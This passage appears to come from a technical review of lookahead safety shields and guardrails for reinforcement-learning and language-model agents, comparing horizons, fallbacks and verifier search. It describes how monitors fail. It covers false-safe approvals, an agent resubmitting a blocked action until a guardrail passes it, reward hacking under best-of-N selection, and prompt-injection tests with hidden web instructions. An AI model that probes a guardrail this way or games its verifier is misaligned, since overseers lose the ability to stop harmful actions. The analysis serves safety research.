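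A third approach keeps the planner close to familiar behaviour. *Back on Track* (2026) samples candidate plans around the action that a robot's existing controller would take, because implausible actions lead the model into states where its errors are easy to exploit. The paper reports that sampling this way reduces this exploitation but does not eliminate it. A planner can limit its own options this way, but a safety check has to judge whatever the agent proposes. For unusual proposals, a check could adapt a method that Sikchi and colleagues use for agents that must learn from a fixed dataset. They train several models and lower a plan's score when the models' predictions about it differ. Unfamiliar plans then score worse instead of better, unless the models all make the same mistake.

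## Safety shields tested at different horizons

Most planning experiments measure reward. Tests of shields give more direct evidence, because researchers can change how far ahead a shield checks and count how often the agent comes to harm. A longer horizon prevented harm in some of these tests, but a very long one caused more harm in others.

When a shield blocks a proposed action, a fallback supplies a different one. The fallback may be a simple rule such as braking, a second policy trained to avoid harm, or the most similar action that passes the check.

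Some shields allow an action if any safe continuation exists, while others estimate how often the agent's current policy would lead to harm.

### Two routes to harm

A shield can allow harm by approving a dangerous action (a false-safe error) or cause harm by raising a false alarm. In earlier examples, a false alarm lost only a little time or reward, but that assumes the fallback is safe. A robot that freezes in mid-stride may fall over, and a car that brakes hard on a motorway may be hit from behind.

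Suppose 2 percent of an agent's proposed actions are dangerous and always cause harm if the shield approves them. The fallback causes harm 5 percent of the times it takes over. The following made-up figures compare a shallow shield with a deep one that misses less but raises more false alarms:

| | Shallow shield | Deep shield |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions approved | 20% | 5% |
| Safe actions blocked | 1% | 20% |
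| Harm from approved actions, per proposal | 0.40% | 0.10% |
| Harm from the fallback, per proposal | 0.13% | 1.08% |
| Total harm, per proposal | 0.53% | 1.18% |

The deep shield misses a quarter as many dangers as the shallow one but leads to more than twice as much harm. It would be safer only if the fallback caused harm less than about 1.6 percent of the time. A designer therefore can't determine from a study that reports only total violations whether to improve the check or the fallback.

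### Harm that lies far ahead

*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) tested ten horizons between 6 and 200 steps in five small simulated worlds. The shield is given the states that can follow each action, but it estimates their probabilities from the agent's experience. It keeps a range for each probability, which narrows as data comes in, and by default it uses the worst value in the range.

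The shield allows an action if the agent could then keep the chance of harm over the whole horizon to 5 percent or less. If no action meets that limit, the shield allows only those within 1 percentage point of the safest. The researchers trained 100 agents for each setting. They then used a model checker, a program that calculates such probabilities exactly, to find the chance that each final policy would lead to harm.

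| Horizon | Crossroads: unsafe episodes | Gravity: unsafe episodes | Gravity: reward | Antlion: unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 40.1% | 47.1% | 24.61 | 3.1% |
| 12 | 40.1% | 33.3% | 23.16 | 3.8% |
| 25 | 40.1% | 21.5% | 22.16 | 4.2% |
| 50 | 40.1% | 13.2% | 19.36 | 4.9% |
| 75 | 40.1% | 6.9% | 13.55 | 4.4% |
| 100 | 0.0% | 4.0% | 8.27 | 4.4% |
| 150 | 0.0% | 2.5% | 3.81 | 3.6% |
| 200 | 0.0% | 1.5% | 1.24 | 3.1% |

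In Crossroads, the agent chooses at the start between a safe road and one that pays more but can end in harm. With a shield horizon of 75 steps or less, agents took the dangerous road and did exactly as badly as agents with no shield. At 100 steps, the harm disappeared. Every violation at the shorter horizons occurred because the shield had wrongly approved the dangerous road as safe at the first junction. A designer who had tested only horizons of 6 to 75 steps would have concluded that a longer horizon made no difference.

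In Gravity, an agent collects rewards near a gravity well that can pull it in. Each increase in the horizon made the agents safer but reduced their reward. At a horizon of 200 steps, they earned 5 percent of the reward they earned at 6 steps.

Much of this lost reward came from uncertainty about the probabilities. When Brorholt and colleagues gave the shield the true probabilities at its default horizon of 100 steps, agents earned a reward of 19.86 with 4.5 percent unsafe episodes, compared with 8.27 and 4.0 percent when the shield used estimated probabilities. With the estimates, the shield blocked many rewarding actions that it would have allowed with the true probabilities.

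The 5 percent limit applies to the whole horizon, so a longer horizon makes the shield stricter as well as letting it look further ahead. If the risk is the same at every step, the limit allows about 0.85 percent per step over 6 steps but only 0.026 percent over 200. Some of the safety gained in Gravity may come from this stricter standard. Separating the two effects would require adjusting the limit for each horizon to keep the permitted risk per step the same.

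Extra depth seems to have made the agents less safe in only one task, Antlion, in which an ant has to walk around a predator to reach a goal. Unsafe episodes rose from 3.1 percent at 6 steps to 4.9 percent at 50, then fell back to 3.1 percent at 200. The change is fairly smooth across the ten horizons, so it may be more than noise, but Brorholt and colleagues do not discuss it or give error margins. They also trained new agents for each horizon. Each shield affected where its agents explored, and therefore the data used for the shield's estimates, so the rise need not have come from the depth of the check itself.

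In the other two tasks, the horizon hardly mattered. One of them, a collision-avoidance task for aircraft, lasts only 20 steps, so longer horizons could not add anything. But it shows another way false alarms can lead to harm. The agent first found an imperfect route and gathered plenty of data about it, so the shield's estimates for that route became precise. Its estimates for safer routes that the agent had rarely tried still had wide ranges, so those routes looked dangerous in the worst case. The shield mostly relied on its fallback rule and kept the agent on the route it knew. As a result, assuming the worst did not always produce a safer policy than assuming the best.

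### When no action passes

Anderson, Chaudhuri and Dillig (2022), in *Guiding Safe Exploration with Weakest Preconditions*, found clearer cases in which long horizons increased violations. Their shield, SPICE, learns a model that predicts one step ahead and approximates it with a linear formula around the current state:

x′ = Ax + Bu + c + Δ

where x is the state, u the action and x′ the next state. A, B and c are fixed numbers for that moment, and Δ is an unknown error within known bounds. SPICE starts from the requirement that every state up to the horizon must be safe. It then works backwards to find which actions meet this requirement even if every error takes its worst value. If the proposed action doesn't, SPICE substitutes the closest one that does. If none does, a simple backup controller takes over.

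The paper gives the example of a car with a speed limit of 1 that is travelling at 0.9. Accelerating by a changes the speed by 0.1a, plus an error of up to 0.01 in either direction. At a horizon of 2, SPICE reduces a proposed acceleration of 1 to 0.8. Assuming the car can accelerate or coast but not brake, the same calculation gives these limits at other horizons:

| Horizon | Highest acceleration allowed now |
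|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0 |
| 11 | No action passes |

At a horizon of 11, even coasting fails the check, because eleven errors of 0.01 could add up to 0.11 and take the car over the limit. If the errors are independent and equally likely to take any value in their range, the chance that they take the car over the limit is about 1 in 80 billion, but the shield still switches to the backup. The worst-case total error grows in proportion to the horizon, even though random errors partly cancel out.

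Anderson and colleagues compared several horizons on ten simulated control tasks. A horizon of one step usually did badly because the agent reached states with no safe action left. On a task with an obstacle, safety violations fell steadily as the horizon grew. But very long horizons raised violations again on adaptive cruise control, on a noisy two-dimensional road, and on a task where a car has to climb out of a valley.

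They explain that the model's errors accumulate over the horizon until no plan satisfies the constraints, and the backup controller cannot always keep the agent safe. On this account, the shield rejects plans that are actually safe. The explanation fits the results, but the paper plots only violations and performance for each horizon, not how often the backup took over, so it is hard to say how much of the increase this mechanism accounts for.

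SPICE's safety theorem does not cover this failure. The theorem guarantees that the agent is still safe after i steps with probability at least (1 − δ)^i, where δ is the chance that the model's error exceeds its bound on a given step. With δ at 1 percent, the guarantee is 95 percent after 5 steps and 61 percent after 50. The theorem assumes that a plan satisfying the constraints exists at every step, which is less likely with a longer horizon. Some controllers are designed to ensure that such a plan always exists, a property called recursive feasibility, but SPICE lacks this property.

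A shortcut in SPICE may cause further false alarms. Safe areas can have complicated shapes, so SPICE divides them into simple overlapping regions. To save computation, it accepts only plans that stay within one region for the entire horizon. A robot that could safely cross into the next region within 20 steps may therefore have an acceptable 5-step plan but no acceptable 20-step plan.

Anderson and colleagues used a horizon of 5 for all ten tasks, although they note that choosing a separate horizon for each task would give better results.

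These violations arise differently from those in the game-tree proofs. In the doomed-action example, every extra state gave the check another chance to misclassify a dangerous state as safe, and one such error was enough to approve the action. SPICE also needs only one acceptable plan, but it evaluates every plan under the model's worst possible errors, so extra depth makes it more likely to block actions. The shield of Brorholt and colleagues is similarly pessimistic, and they varied the horizon only in its worst-case version. Neither study tests whether a longer horizon increases false-safe approvals in a shield that approves an action when any one of many noisy estimates is good.

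### Predicting a fall

A safety critic can judge an action without simulating anything. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) trained one to estimate whether a simulated four-legged robot would stay on its feet for the next H steps. They used the horizon to label the training data, marking a state as unsafe if the robot fails within H steps of it.

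The shield combines safety estimates from five trained critics, giving more weight to the lowest ones to keep the result cautious. When the estimated safety falls too quickly, the shield makes the smallest change to the robot's action that should correct this. It has no separate fallback, so a false alarm makes it alter an action that was already fine.

The researchers tested horizons of 1, 10, 25 and 50 steps, with five training runs for each. A step lasts a fiftieth of a second, so the longest horizon is one second. They trained the robot on flat ground and then tested it with noisy actions, harder pushes and uneven ground.

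A horizon of 25 steps gave the best results overall. The one-step critic missed failures that developed gradually. With a horizon of 50, the robot earned less reward and in some conditions completed fewer runs. Ju and colleagues attribute this to long-horizon critics being harder to train and too cautious in unfamiliar conditions, which makes the shield intervene too often.

The difficulty arises partly because a fall one second from now may depend on a push that has not happened yet. Nothing in the robot's present state indicates that push, but the state is still labeled unsafe. The researchers reduce this problem by giving unsafe states less weight the further they are from the fall. A state 10 steps before the fall gets 60 percent of the weight of a state at the moment of the fall, and a state 50 steps before gets 8 percent.

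They also compared their critic with one modelled on SafeFall, an earlier system whose training labels mark only the last tenth of a second before a fall as unsafe. On flat ground, their critic warned of falls 30 steps ahead on average, compared with 12 for the SafeFall version. It missed fewer unsafe episodes (8.0 percent, compared with 16.8 percent) but raised false alarms in more safe ones (7.4 percent, compared with 1.6 percent). The direction of these differences is more trustworthy than the exact figures, because the paper also reports an overall accuracy of only about 62 percent for both systems, which does not fit such low error rates.

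The 50-step shield was too restrictive and sometimes reduced success, probably because of false alarms. But the researchers trained a new critic and a new walking policy for every horizon, so a poorly trained critic could have caused the same decline. It is also unclear which horizon the main comparisons used, because the paper's list of settings gives 5 but the text recommends 25.

### Warnings with no safe alternative

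*Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (Younger, 2026) tested a safety check built into the planner. A simulated robot has to drive to one goal after another without entering any hazards, and the episode ends at its first violation. The planner simulates its plans in a world model learned from recorded data. A learned barrier estimates the robot's distance from the nearest hazard, minus a safety margin. A plan passes if no step uses up more than 5 percent of the remaining distance.

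Every planner Younger tested became safer as the horizon grew from 10 to 20 to 30 steps. This is weak evidence about depth, though, because Younger trained a separate world model for each horizon. A model trained on 30-step sequences may be better than one trained on 10-step sequences.

Each setting also had only 30 episodes. If 3 of them end in a violation, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate is about 3.5 to 26 percent. The main planner's average computing time rose from 0.4–0.7 seconds per step to 2.2–3.6 seconds. This delay is harmless in a simulation that waits for the planner, but a moving robot could hit something in that time.

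The barrier predicted violations well. At a horizon of 10, violations followed within ten steps for 0.04 percent of the plans that passed its check and 3 percent of those that failed. For each planner, between 93 and 98 percent of violations came after a plan had failed the check.

Plans wrongly approved as safe therefore explain only a small share of the harm. In most cases, the check correctly detected danger, but Younger had not given the planner a fallback, so the planner carried out the plan that had failed the check. In the main comparison, 21 percent of episodes ended in a violation with Younger's own planner, and 25 percent with each of the two alternatives.

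Younger suggests adding a fallback for these moments. About 3 percent of the failed plans were followed by a violation within ten steps, so the robot would do better to carry on if the fallback caused harm more often than that.

Changing the safety margin shows more clearly that a stricter check can increase violations. On the easier of the two tasks, raising the margin from zero to half a metre reduced violations from 57 to 7 percent. On the harder task, which has more obstacles, violations fell from 37 percent with no margin to 13 percent with a margin of 0.1 or 0.2 metres, then rose to 43 percent at half a metre.

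At that margin, the planner found no acceptable plan nearby on 26 percent of steps. It then looked for one that broke the rules as little as possible. SPICE showed a similar pattern at very long horizons, although here the margin made the check stricter and the depth stayed the same. A longer horizon and a larger margin both reduce the number of acceptable plans, so a designer who extends the horizon without reducing the margin could end up with none.

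More search at a fixed depth did not make the robot safer either. Younger gave two sampling planners 128 times as many candidate plans per round. On the easier task, one planner's violation rate rose from 23 to 24 percent and the other's from 18 to 26 percent. Each rate is based on about 120 episodes, so even the larger change could be due to chance.

### Ending a short simulation with a safety critic

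A longer search with an exact simulator does not accumulate model errors. Bounded prescience shielding, developed by Giacobbe and colleagues, has this advantage because it tries out possible futures in a copy of the Atari game, up to five steps ahead. *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023) reports that it reduced several kinds of violation in which the harm was close. In this case, lookahead reduced false-safe approvals. But in the worst case the shield has to try every path, and a game with 18 actions has about 1.9 million five-step paths. Looking one step further would multiply that number by 18.

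Goodall and Belardinelli instead simulate only 15 steps in a learned world model, then use a safety critic to estimate the danger beyond that point. This extends the shield's check to 30 steps, or about two seconds of play. In their conveyor-belt example, a critic can learn that squares on the belt are dangerous even when the simulation is too short to reach the acid at the end.

The shield simulates 512 futures under the agent's current policy and approves the action if at least 507 of them (99 percent) look safe. A few futures wrongly predicted to be safe are therefore not enough to get a dangerous action approved, whereas one would be enough if the shield only looked for a single safe continuation.

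In the later version of this work, Goodall and Belardinelli proved that the chance of a violation over n steps can be estimated to within ε if the model's error per step is at most ε/n. Error here is total variation distance, the largest difference between the true and the predicted probability of any event. For their ε of 0.09, this allows an error of 1.8 percent per step over 5 steps, 0.6 percent over 15 and 0.3 percent over 30. The number of simulated futures needed does not depend on the horizon, and simulating more of them does not compensate for a model that is too inaccurate for a long horizon.

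Adding a critic avoids these accumulating errors but brings in errors of its own. The shield counts a simulated future as safe if

c₁ + γc₂ + … + γ¹³c₁₄ + V < γ²⁹C

Here C is the cost of a violation, c₁ to c₁₄ are the predicted costs at each step, and V is the critic's estimate of the cost still to come. The discount factor γ is 0.999 in the first version, so the limit on the right is 0.97C. A clear violation during the simulation exceeds this limit. But the critic estimates an average cost, so if its estimate reflects a 50 percent chance of a later violation, V is at most about 0.5C and the future still counts as safe. Under this formula, the critic extends the lookahead mainly for harm it predicts to be nearly certain.

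The shield also trains two critics and uses the lower of their danger estimates to avoid being too cautious. As in the earlier threshold examples, taking the lower of two noisy estimates makes the result too low on average. Both choices make false alarms rarer and false-safe errors more common.

The shield still reduced violations during training in all five Atari games that Goodall and Belardinelli tested:

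| Game | Violations without the shield | Violations with the shield | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | 18,745 | 12,638 | 33% |
| Double Dunk | 877,499 | 66,248 | 92% |
| Enduro | 167,933 | 132,147 | 21% |
| Kung-Fu Master | 427,476 | 10,936 | 97% |
| Seaquest | 73,641 | 40,147 | 45% |

The first version, which used an older world model, reduced violations by 27 percent in Assault and 69 percent in Seaquest. Each figure comes from a single training run. Much of the reduction may be due to the fallback, a second policy trained only to avoid violations. Goodall and Belardinelli kept the horizon fixed throughout, so these results show that the shield as a whole helped, but not that 30 steps were better than 15 or 5.

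The SPICE study allows a more direct comparison between a critic and a short search. Anderson and colleagues built a second version of their system in which a safety critic replaced the five-step check and left the rest unchanged. These are the violations during training on six of the ten tasks:

| Task | Safety critic | Five-step check |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 137 | 286 |
| Car racing | 1,047 | 1,169 |
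| Obstacle, second version | 1,773 | 1,861 |
| Obstacle, first version | 124 | 2 |
| Pendulum | 2,610 | 1,211 |
| Mountain car | 2,389 | 6 |

Over all ten tasks, SPICE's five-step check had 73 percent fewer violations on average than the critic. The critic did better on three tasks, and the researchers suggest that it may have detected harm more than five steps away. On adaptive cruise control, SPICE could not solve this problem by searching much further ahead, because very long horizons increased its violations.

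Anderson and colleagues point out that a critic also needs data from several unsafe runs before its estimates become useful, while their check needs only enough data to predict the next step. Unsafe runs are harmless in a game or simulator, but if the harm is a real catastrophe, the designer has to get examples of harm elsewhere, such as from a simulator or records of past accidents.

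## Language-model agents that simulate consequences or search with a verifier

Most of the shields described so far learn from data about their own task. A language model already has general knowledge of what happens when someone submits an order or deletes a folder, so an agent can use one to predict the result of an action without further training. Some agents predict the state that would follow each candidate action and score that state. Others generate several continuations, such as alternative solutions to a problem, and use a verifier, a model trained to rate the quality of continuations, to choose among them.

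More lookahead can mean simulating more steps (depth), comparing more candidates (breadth), or writing longer reasoning before acting. A result about one of these may not hold for the others. *The Depth Ceiling* (2026) tested latent planning, which a model does internally instead of in written steps. Larger models handled many more branches but planned hardly any deeper. Even GPT-5.4, which is far more capable than GPT-4o, planned only one step deeper without worked examples.

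### Simulating what a click will do

An agent on a live website cannot explore by trial and error, because it may be unable to undo an order or a changed privacy setting. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built a web agent called WebDreamer that simulates its options instead, described in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* A language model proposes several actions and describes in words how the page would change after each. To simulate more steps, it generates the next action from the predicted page and repeats the process. The model then scores each simulated sequence as complete (1), on track (0.5) or incorrect (0). The agent averages the scores over several simulations, carries out the first action with the highest average, and starts again from the real page.

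WebDreamer completed 37 percent of 100 tasks on real websites when it simulated one step ahead, compared with 26 percent for an agent that did not simulate. Simulating two or three steps ahead still beat that agent, but by less. Gu and colleagues traced the decline to imagined actions that were not available on the predicted page. The model tended to invent whatever step would help complete the task, so after two or three steps every option looked fairly good.

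In a safety check, the same habit could cause false-safe errors. For example, the model might simulate deleting a folder and then restoring it from a backup that does not exist. The doomed action in the earlier example looked safe because the evaluation misjudged a real state, whereas here the model would invent a way to recover.

Mei, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested simulations of one to four steps on web and desktop tasks in *R-WoM*. WebDreamer's success rate declined beyond two steps. Their own system, R-WoM, which gives the model relevant tutorials, did best at about three. In a separate test of prediction, models chose the correct next page from two options 77 to 86 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50 percent. When the models wrote whole plans, only 50 to 65 percent matched the correct procedure, but tutorials raised this to between 85 and 95 percent. The planning test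 had only 40 tasks.

R-WoM generates its entire simulation as one long chain of reasoning, so simulating more steps makes the chain longer. Its best horizon may therefore depend on how well the model handles long reasoning as well as how far ahead it can predict.

Mei and colleagues also replaced WebDreamer's three-level score because it often failed to distinguish between plausible options. R-WoM instead ranks the simulated futures against each other, but a ranking does not show whether even the best action is safe.

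### Replacing predictions with the real future

A deeper simulation can fail because its predictions are wrong or because the model misjudges the predicted outcomes. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model*, separated these causes by showing some agents the actual results of each candidate action. They saved the state of a virtual computer, carried out the action, took screenshots of what followed, and restored the computer. A language-model judge then chose among three candidates. The number of candidates stayed the same, so only the depth and source of the future screens changed.

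Without any simulation, the agent completed 43.8 percent of 360 desktop tasks within 15 actions and 47.4 percent within 50. The table gives the change in percentage points when the judge also received simulated or real futures:

| Future given to the judge | 15 actions, 1 step ahead | 15 actions, 2 steps ahead | 50 actions, 1 step ahead | 50 actions, 2 steps ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebDreamer's predictions | −2.4 | −3.7 | −0.4 | +0.1 |
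| R-WoM's predictions, without tutorials | +0.4 | +1.1 | +0.8 | +2.0 |
| Real screenshots | +0.9 | +4.2 | −0.6 | +3.2 |

A second step of lookahead clearly helped when the agent used real outcomes. With WebDreamer's predictions, the second step lowered success by another 1.3 points under the 15-action limit, but repeated runs typically varied by about that much, and the decline disappeared under the 50-action limit. This is weak evidence that depth itself did harm. The gap in success between using predicted and real outcomes is more convincing, especially at two steps.

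Even real screenshots of future states stopped helping once the agent had a tutorial for the task. Within 15 actions, it completed 51.7 percent of tasks without looking ahead, and 49.4, 51.6 and 50.5 percent with screenshots from one, two and three steps ahead. To find out why, Nguyen and colleagues had another language model classify 2,116 failures. Most often, the agent misjudged whether it had finished the task, and the judge chose to stop too early. A model that cannot recognise an unfinished task from a real screenshot may also fail to recognise a trap state that way.

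Other work suggests the same. *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (2026) cites findings that language models choose the right action far more often when given the true outcome of each candidate action, that noisy predictions make their choices worse, and that agents with access to an accurate simulator rarely use it well.

Errors can accumulate quickly in a long simulation. *Agentic vs. Parametric World Models* (2026) estimates that one language-model planner makes an average of 3.1 errors in ten steps, which gives a 97.8 percent chance of at least one error if errors are independent. The estimates for a hybrid planner are 1.3 errors and 75.3 percent. But in live tests on four planning benchmarks, both kinds of planner completed every task, although they hallucinated 17.6 percent of states without the hybrid method and 3.5 percent with it. As in the earlier grid world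 with irrelevant errors, many of the mistakes did not affect success.

Predictions can also fail at the first step when other people's choices matter. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) used Diplomacy, a board game in which several players give their orders at the same time. An agent predicted the board after each of its candidate moves and chose the move with the best predicted result. These predictions helped mainly when the model knew what the other players would do. The models also misjudged the effects of actions that nobody had taken. This is a particular problem for a safety check, which must evaluate actions before they happen.

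These experiments measured only whether the agent completed its task or predicted correctly, not whether it caused more harm when it looked further ahead.

### The case for lookahead in guardrails

A guardrail for a language-model agent does much the same job as a shield in reinforcement learning. Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026) argue in *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* that guardrails should look ahead. They focus on systems that talk with people in settings such as schools and therapy, where harm often builds up over a conversation. A mental-health assistant might respond acceptably to each message but miss signs of danger that accumulate over several.

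They therefore treat safety as a property of the whole sequence of states. Like a shield in robotics, a guardrail should block actions that could lead to harm within a finite horizon and have a simple, conservative fallback.

Harm that builds up gradually is a good reason to look beyond the next response, but Ramnauth and colleagues did not compare horizons, so their work does not establish how far to look. The robotics methods they cite can give guarantees because engineers know the rules of motion and can limit the size of the errors. Nobody has a comparable model of how a distressed person will respond in a conversation. Ramnauth and colleagues have used their own framework for small talk, autism therapy and calming conflicts in schools, but they acknowledge that it offers no absolute guarantee, because it is hard to estimate the state of a conversation and turn social norms into precise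 rules.

### Guardrails that predict harm

Chen and colleagues designed their guardrail, SafePred, to consider long-term consequences without simulating every step. They regard long simulations as unreliable, partly because an attacker or a change in the environment can alter the course of events at any point. For each proposed action, a language model predicts the next screen and, separately, the broad effect on the task, such as whether the action creates an obstacle that the agent cannot remove. It then checks both predictions against a list of safety policies.

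On a test with hidden malicious instructions in web pages, SafePred raised the share of runs that complied with the policies from 54.8 to 97.6 percent. But Chen and colleagues classify these attacks as short-term risks, so the result is weak evidence about distant harm. On tasks with long-term risks, compliance was 93.2 percent without a guardrail, 100 percent with SafePred, and 93.1 percent with SafePred but no long-term prediction. This suggests that the long-term prediction produced the gain, but the percentages fit a set of only 44 tasks, in which case the difference is three tasks.

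*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) looks one step ahead but also considers earlier steps. In one example, an agent finds an internal file, moves it to a workspace folder and later creates a public link to it. Each action looks routine, but together they expose confidential data. DreamGuard keeps a compact summary of the run so far, predicts how the next action would change it, and combines the immediate danger with the accumulated risk. Each check takes 25 milliseconds on average.

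In long runs that became unsafe, DreamGuard intervened before the first hazardous action 96.3 percent of the time. That figure does not account for false alarms. In a live test, DreamGuard preserved 90.4 percent of the agent's usefulness, so it was not simply stopping everything. However, many live runs were still unsafe, with a safety rate of 72.9 percent.

### When the agent gets a forecast

Zhao and colleagues ran the broadest test of predictive guardrails, using four models on office-style workflows with rules about access and privacy, and on simulated household tasks. The table compares agents without a predictor to agents whose actions a predictor could block. The workflow score measures compliance with the safety rules, from 0 to 100. The household figure is the share of runs in which the agent completed the task and passed the safety checks.

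| Model | Workflow safety, no predictor | Workflow safety, blocking | Safe household success, no predictor | Safe household success, blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 85.1 | 23.0% | 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 72.2 | 20.4% | 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 74.5 | 28.3% | 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 78.3 | 27.5% | 26.0% |

Blocking improved safety in the workflows for every model, but in the household tasks it clearly helped only Gemini. The household figure can also fall because the agent completes fewer tasks, so a lower figure does not necessarily mean more harm. Blocking used about six times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) in the workflows and three times as many in the household tasks.

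Optional predictions sometimes made agents less safe. When Qwen could consult a predictor but did not have to follow it, its workflow score fell from 76.8 to 73.4. The score also fell with predictions from two other models, by 5.9 and 4.8 points. Records of individual runs suggest how this can happen. An agent preparing to file a compliance report asked for a prediction, received a risk score of zero, and filed the report unchanged, which broke an access rule. In another run, the agent treated a score of zero as proof that it had met all the conditions for a public complaint.

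Zhao and colleagues also ran the proposed action in a separate copy of the environment and used the real result in place of the prediction. This raised Gemini's workflow score from 72.2 to 82.4 but made almost no difference for Qwen or GLM. Knowing the exact result of one step did not prevent violations later in the run.

Reversing the predictor's verdicts raised Qwen's safety score to 90.1 but lowered its task completion score from 82.4 to 13.7. This broken guardrail blocks harmless actions, but it would look better than the working one if safety were the only score reported.

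None of these live tests varied the number of steps predicted. Zhao and colleagues studied the horizon separately, using recorded runs. They asked models to judge whether the current action was risky and whether each of up to five later actions would be. Several models missed a much larger share of the risks in later actions than in the current one, though their overall accuracy stayed fairly steady. The drop in detection was uneven, and one model, Qwen-AgentWorld, found risks at a comparatively stable rate.

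A predictor can miss a later risk because it wrongly predicts the agent's action or because it fails to recognise that the action is dangerous. The recordings do not separate these two causes, but they allow a comparison between simulating each step and judging the later action directly. For Qwen3.5-27B, with the full rules available, step-by-step simulation was more accurate overall at the sixth action but detected fewer of the risks. A safety check based on simulation would therefore make more false-safe errors despite its higher accuracy. But a live guardrail can check for the danger again before the later action happens, which helps unless the agent has already entered a trap state.

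### Asking again until the check says yes

A blocked agent usually proposes a revised action, so repeated checks can amount to a search even when the guardrail looks only one step ahead. In one of Zhao and colleagues' household runs, an agent proposed pouring water into a mug beside a live power strip. The guardrail blocked the action and advised switching the strip off, but the simulation did not allow that. When the agent proposed pouring again, the predictor gave a risk of 0.45, below the limit of 0.7, and the guardrail let the action through. The run then failed its safety check.

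Suppose a guardrail wrongly approves 5 percent of dangerous proposals, and an agent keeps submitting dangerous ones until one passes. If the errors are independent, the chance that a dangerous action gets through is 23 percent within five attempts and 40 percent within ten. This is an effect of breadth, since the simulation never gets deeper. The guardrail's errors will often be correlated across revisions of the same action, which lowers these figures, and a revision may also be safer than the original. Chen and colleagues limit the number of attempts, as do Zhao and colleagues.

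### More search against an imperfect verifier

Verifier-guided search is designed to make many such attempts. In mathematics, for example, a language model writes several possible next steps, a verifier scores the partial solutions, and the program continues from the best ones. The simplest alternative is repeated sampling, in which the model writes complete solutions independently and none are discarded partway.

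*Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared verifier-guided search with repeated sampling at different numbers of samples. With a verifier that judged individual steps, guided search was at first more than 20 percent ahead, but its advantage shrank as the number of samples grew. In one comparison using a verifier that estimated whether a partial solution would lead to the right answer, repeated sampling overtook guided search at 4 samples and was about 20 percent ahead at 32. The problem was worse for harder questions.

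Guided search still improved with more samples, but more slowly than repeated sampling, so this experiment does not show that more search lowers accuracy. A likely reason is that a verifier can discard every correct partial solution, and drawing more samples from the remaining ones then helps little. This becomes more likely with depth, because a verifier that has a 90 percent chance of keeping the only correct path at each step has a 43 percent chance of keeping it through eight steps. In a safety check, rejecting a correct path would correspond to a false alarm.

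The opposite error, overrating an answer, matters more when the program chooses among finished answers. Best-of-N selection generates N answers and picks the one with the highest score. A larger N makes it more likely to find an excellent answer, but also strengthens the optimizer's curse. Researchers call it reward hacking when selection favors overrated answers as a result.

A made-up example shows how the balance can change. One answer in 1,000 is harmful, but the verifier wrongly gives it the top score of 1. Twenty percent of answers are good and score 0.9, and the rest are useless and score 0.5.

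| Answers compared | Good answer chosen | Harmful answer chosen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 88.4% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 90.5% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 36.8% | 63.2% |
| 8,192 | under 0.1% | over 99.9% |

Going from 10 to 100 answers still raises the success rate slightly, but it makes harmful choices more than nine times as common. A designer who measured only task success would choose 100. If a harmful answer loses 1,000 units and a useless one loses 1, selecting from even 10 answers is worse than using a single answer without selection.

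### Selecting pessimistically

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) analyses this problem and proposes a method called InferenceTimePessimism. Instead of always taking the highest score, it limits how far a high score can raise the chance of choosing a rare answer. If the language model writes answer y with probability π(y) and the verifier gives it a score r(y), the method aims to choose it with probability

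π(y) · max(0, r(y) − λ) / β

The designer sets β, which controls the amount of caution, and the program calculates λ so that the probabilities add up to 1.

In the example above, a β of 0.05 makes λ about 0.65. The method then chooses a good answer 99.3 percent of the time and the harmful one 0.7 percent. Once the program has enough samples to apply the rule accurately, generating more does not change these figures, whereas best-of-N keeps getting worse. But the harmful answer is still seven times as likely as it would be without selection.

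The result also depends on choosing β well. At a β of 1, the harmful answer's share falls to 0.14 percent, but the method finds a good answer only 26 percent of the time. At a β of 0.0001, it always chooses the harmful answer. To set β for a safety check, a designer would need to know how often dangerous actions get top scores, which is hard to measure when such actions are rare.

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* compares the two methods on two sets of mathematics problems and a general knowledge test, using four verifiers and up to 8,192 answers per question. The experiments measure whether the chosen answer is correct as the number of answers varies. They do not vary how many steps an agent simulates, so they do not establish that pessimistic selection would protect an agent that simulates more steps.

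*Best-of-Tails* (2026) argues that when the verifier's scores are informative, pessimistic methods can prevent a model from finding outstanding answers. The right amount of pessimism then depends on both the verifier's accuracy and how its scores are distributed among the candidates.

*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) analyses best-of-N more favourably and includes results for win rate, which is how often a best-of-N answer beats one from another system. Win rate is a reasonable measure for a chatbot, but it counts a catastrophic answer as one lost comparison, the same as a slightly clumsy one. A selection method can therefore have an excellent win rate and still be too dangerous to use as a safety check.

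## Look-ahead time in aircraft warning systems

Aviation has used lookahead safety checks for decades. These systems predict where aircraft will soon be and warn a controller or pilot of danger. Researchers have measured the systems' errors at many look-ahead times (the field's term for lookahead depth), and can use recorded flights to check which warnings were right.

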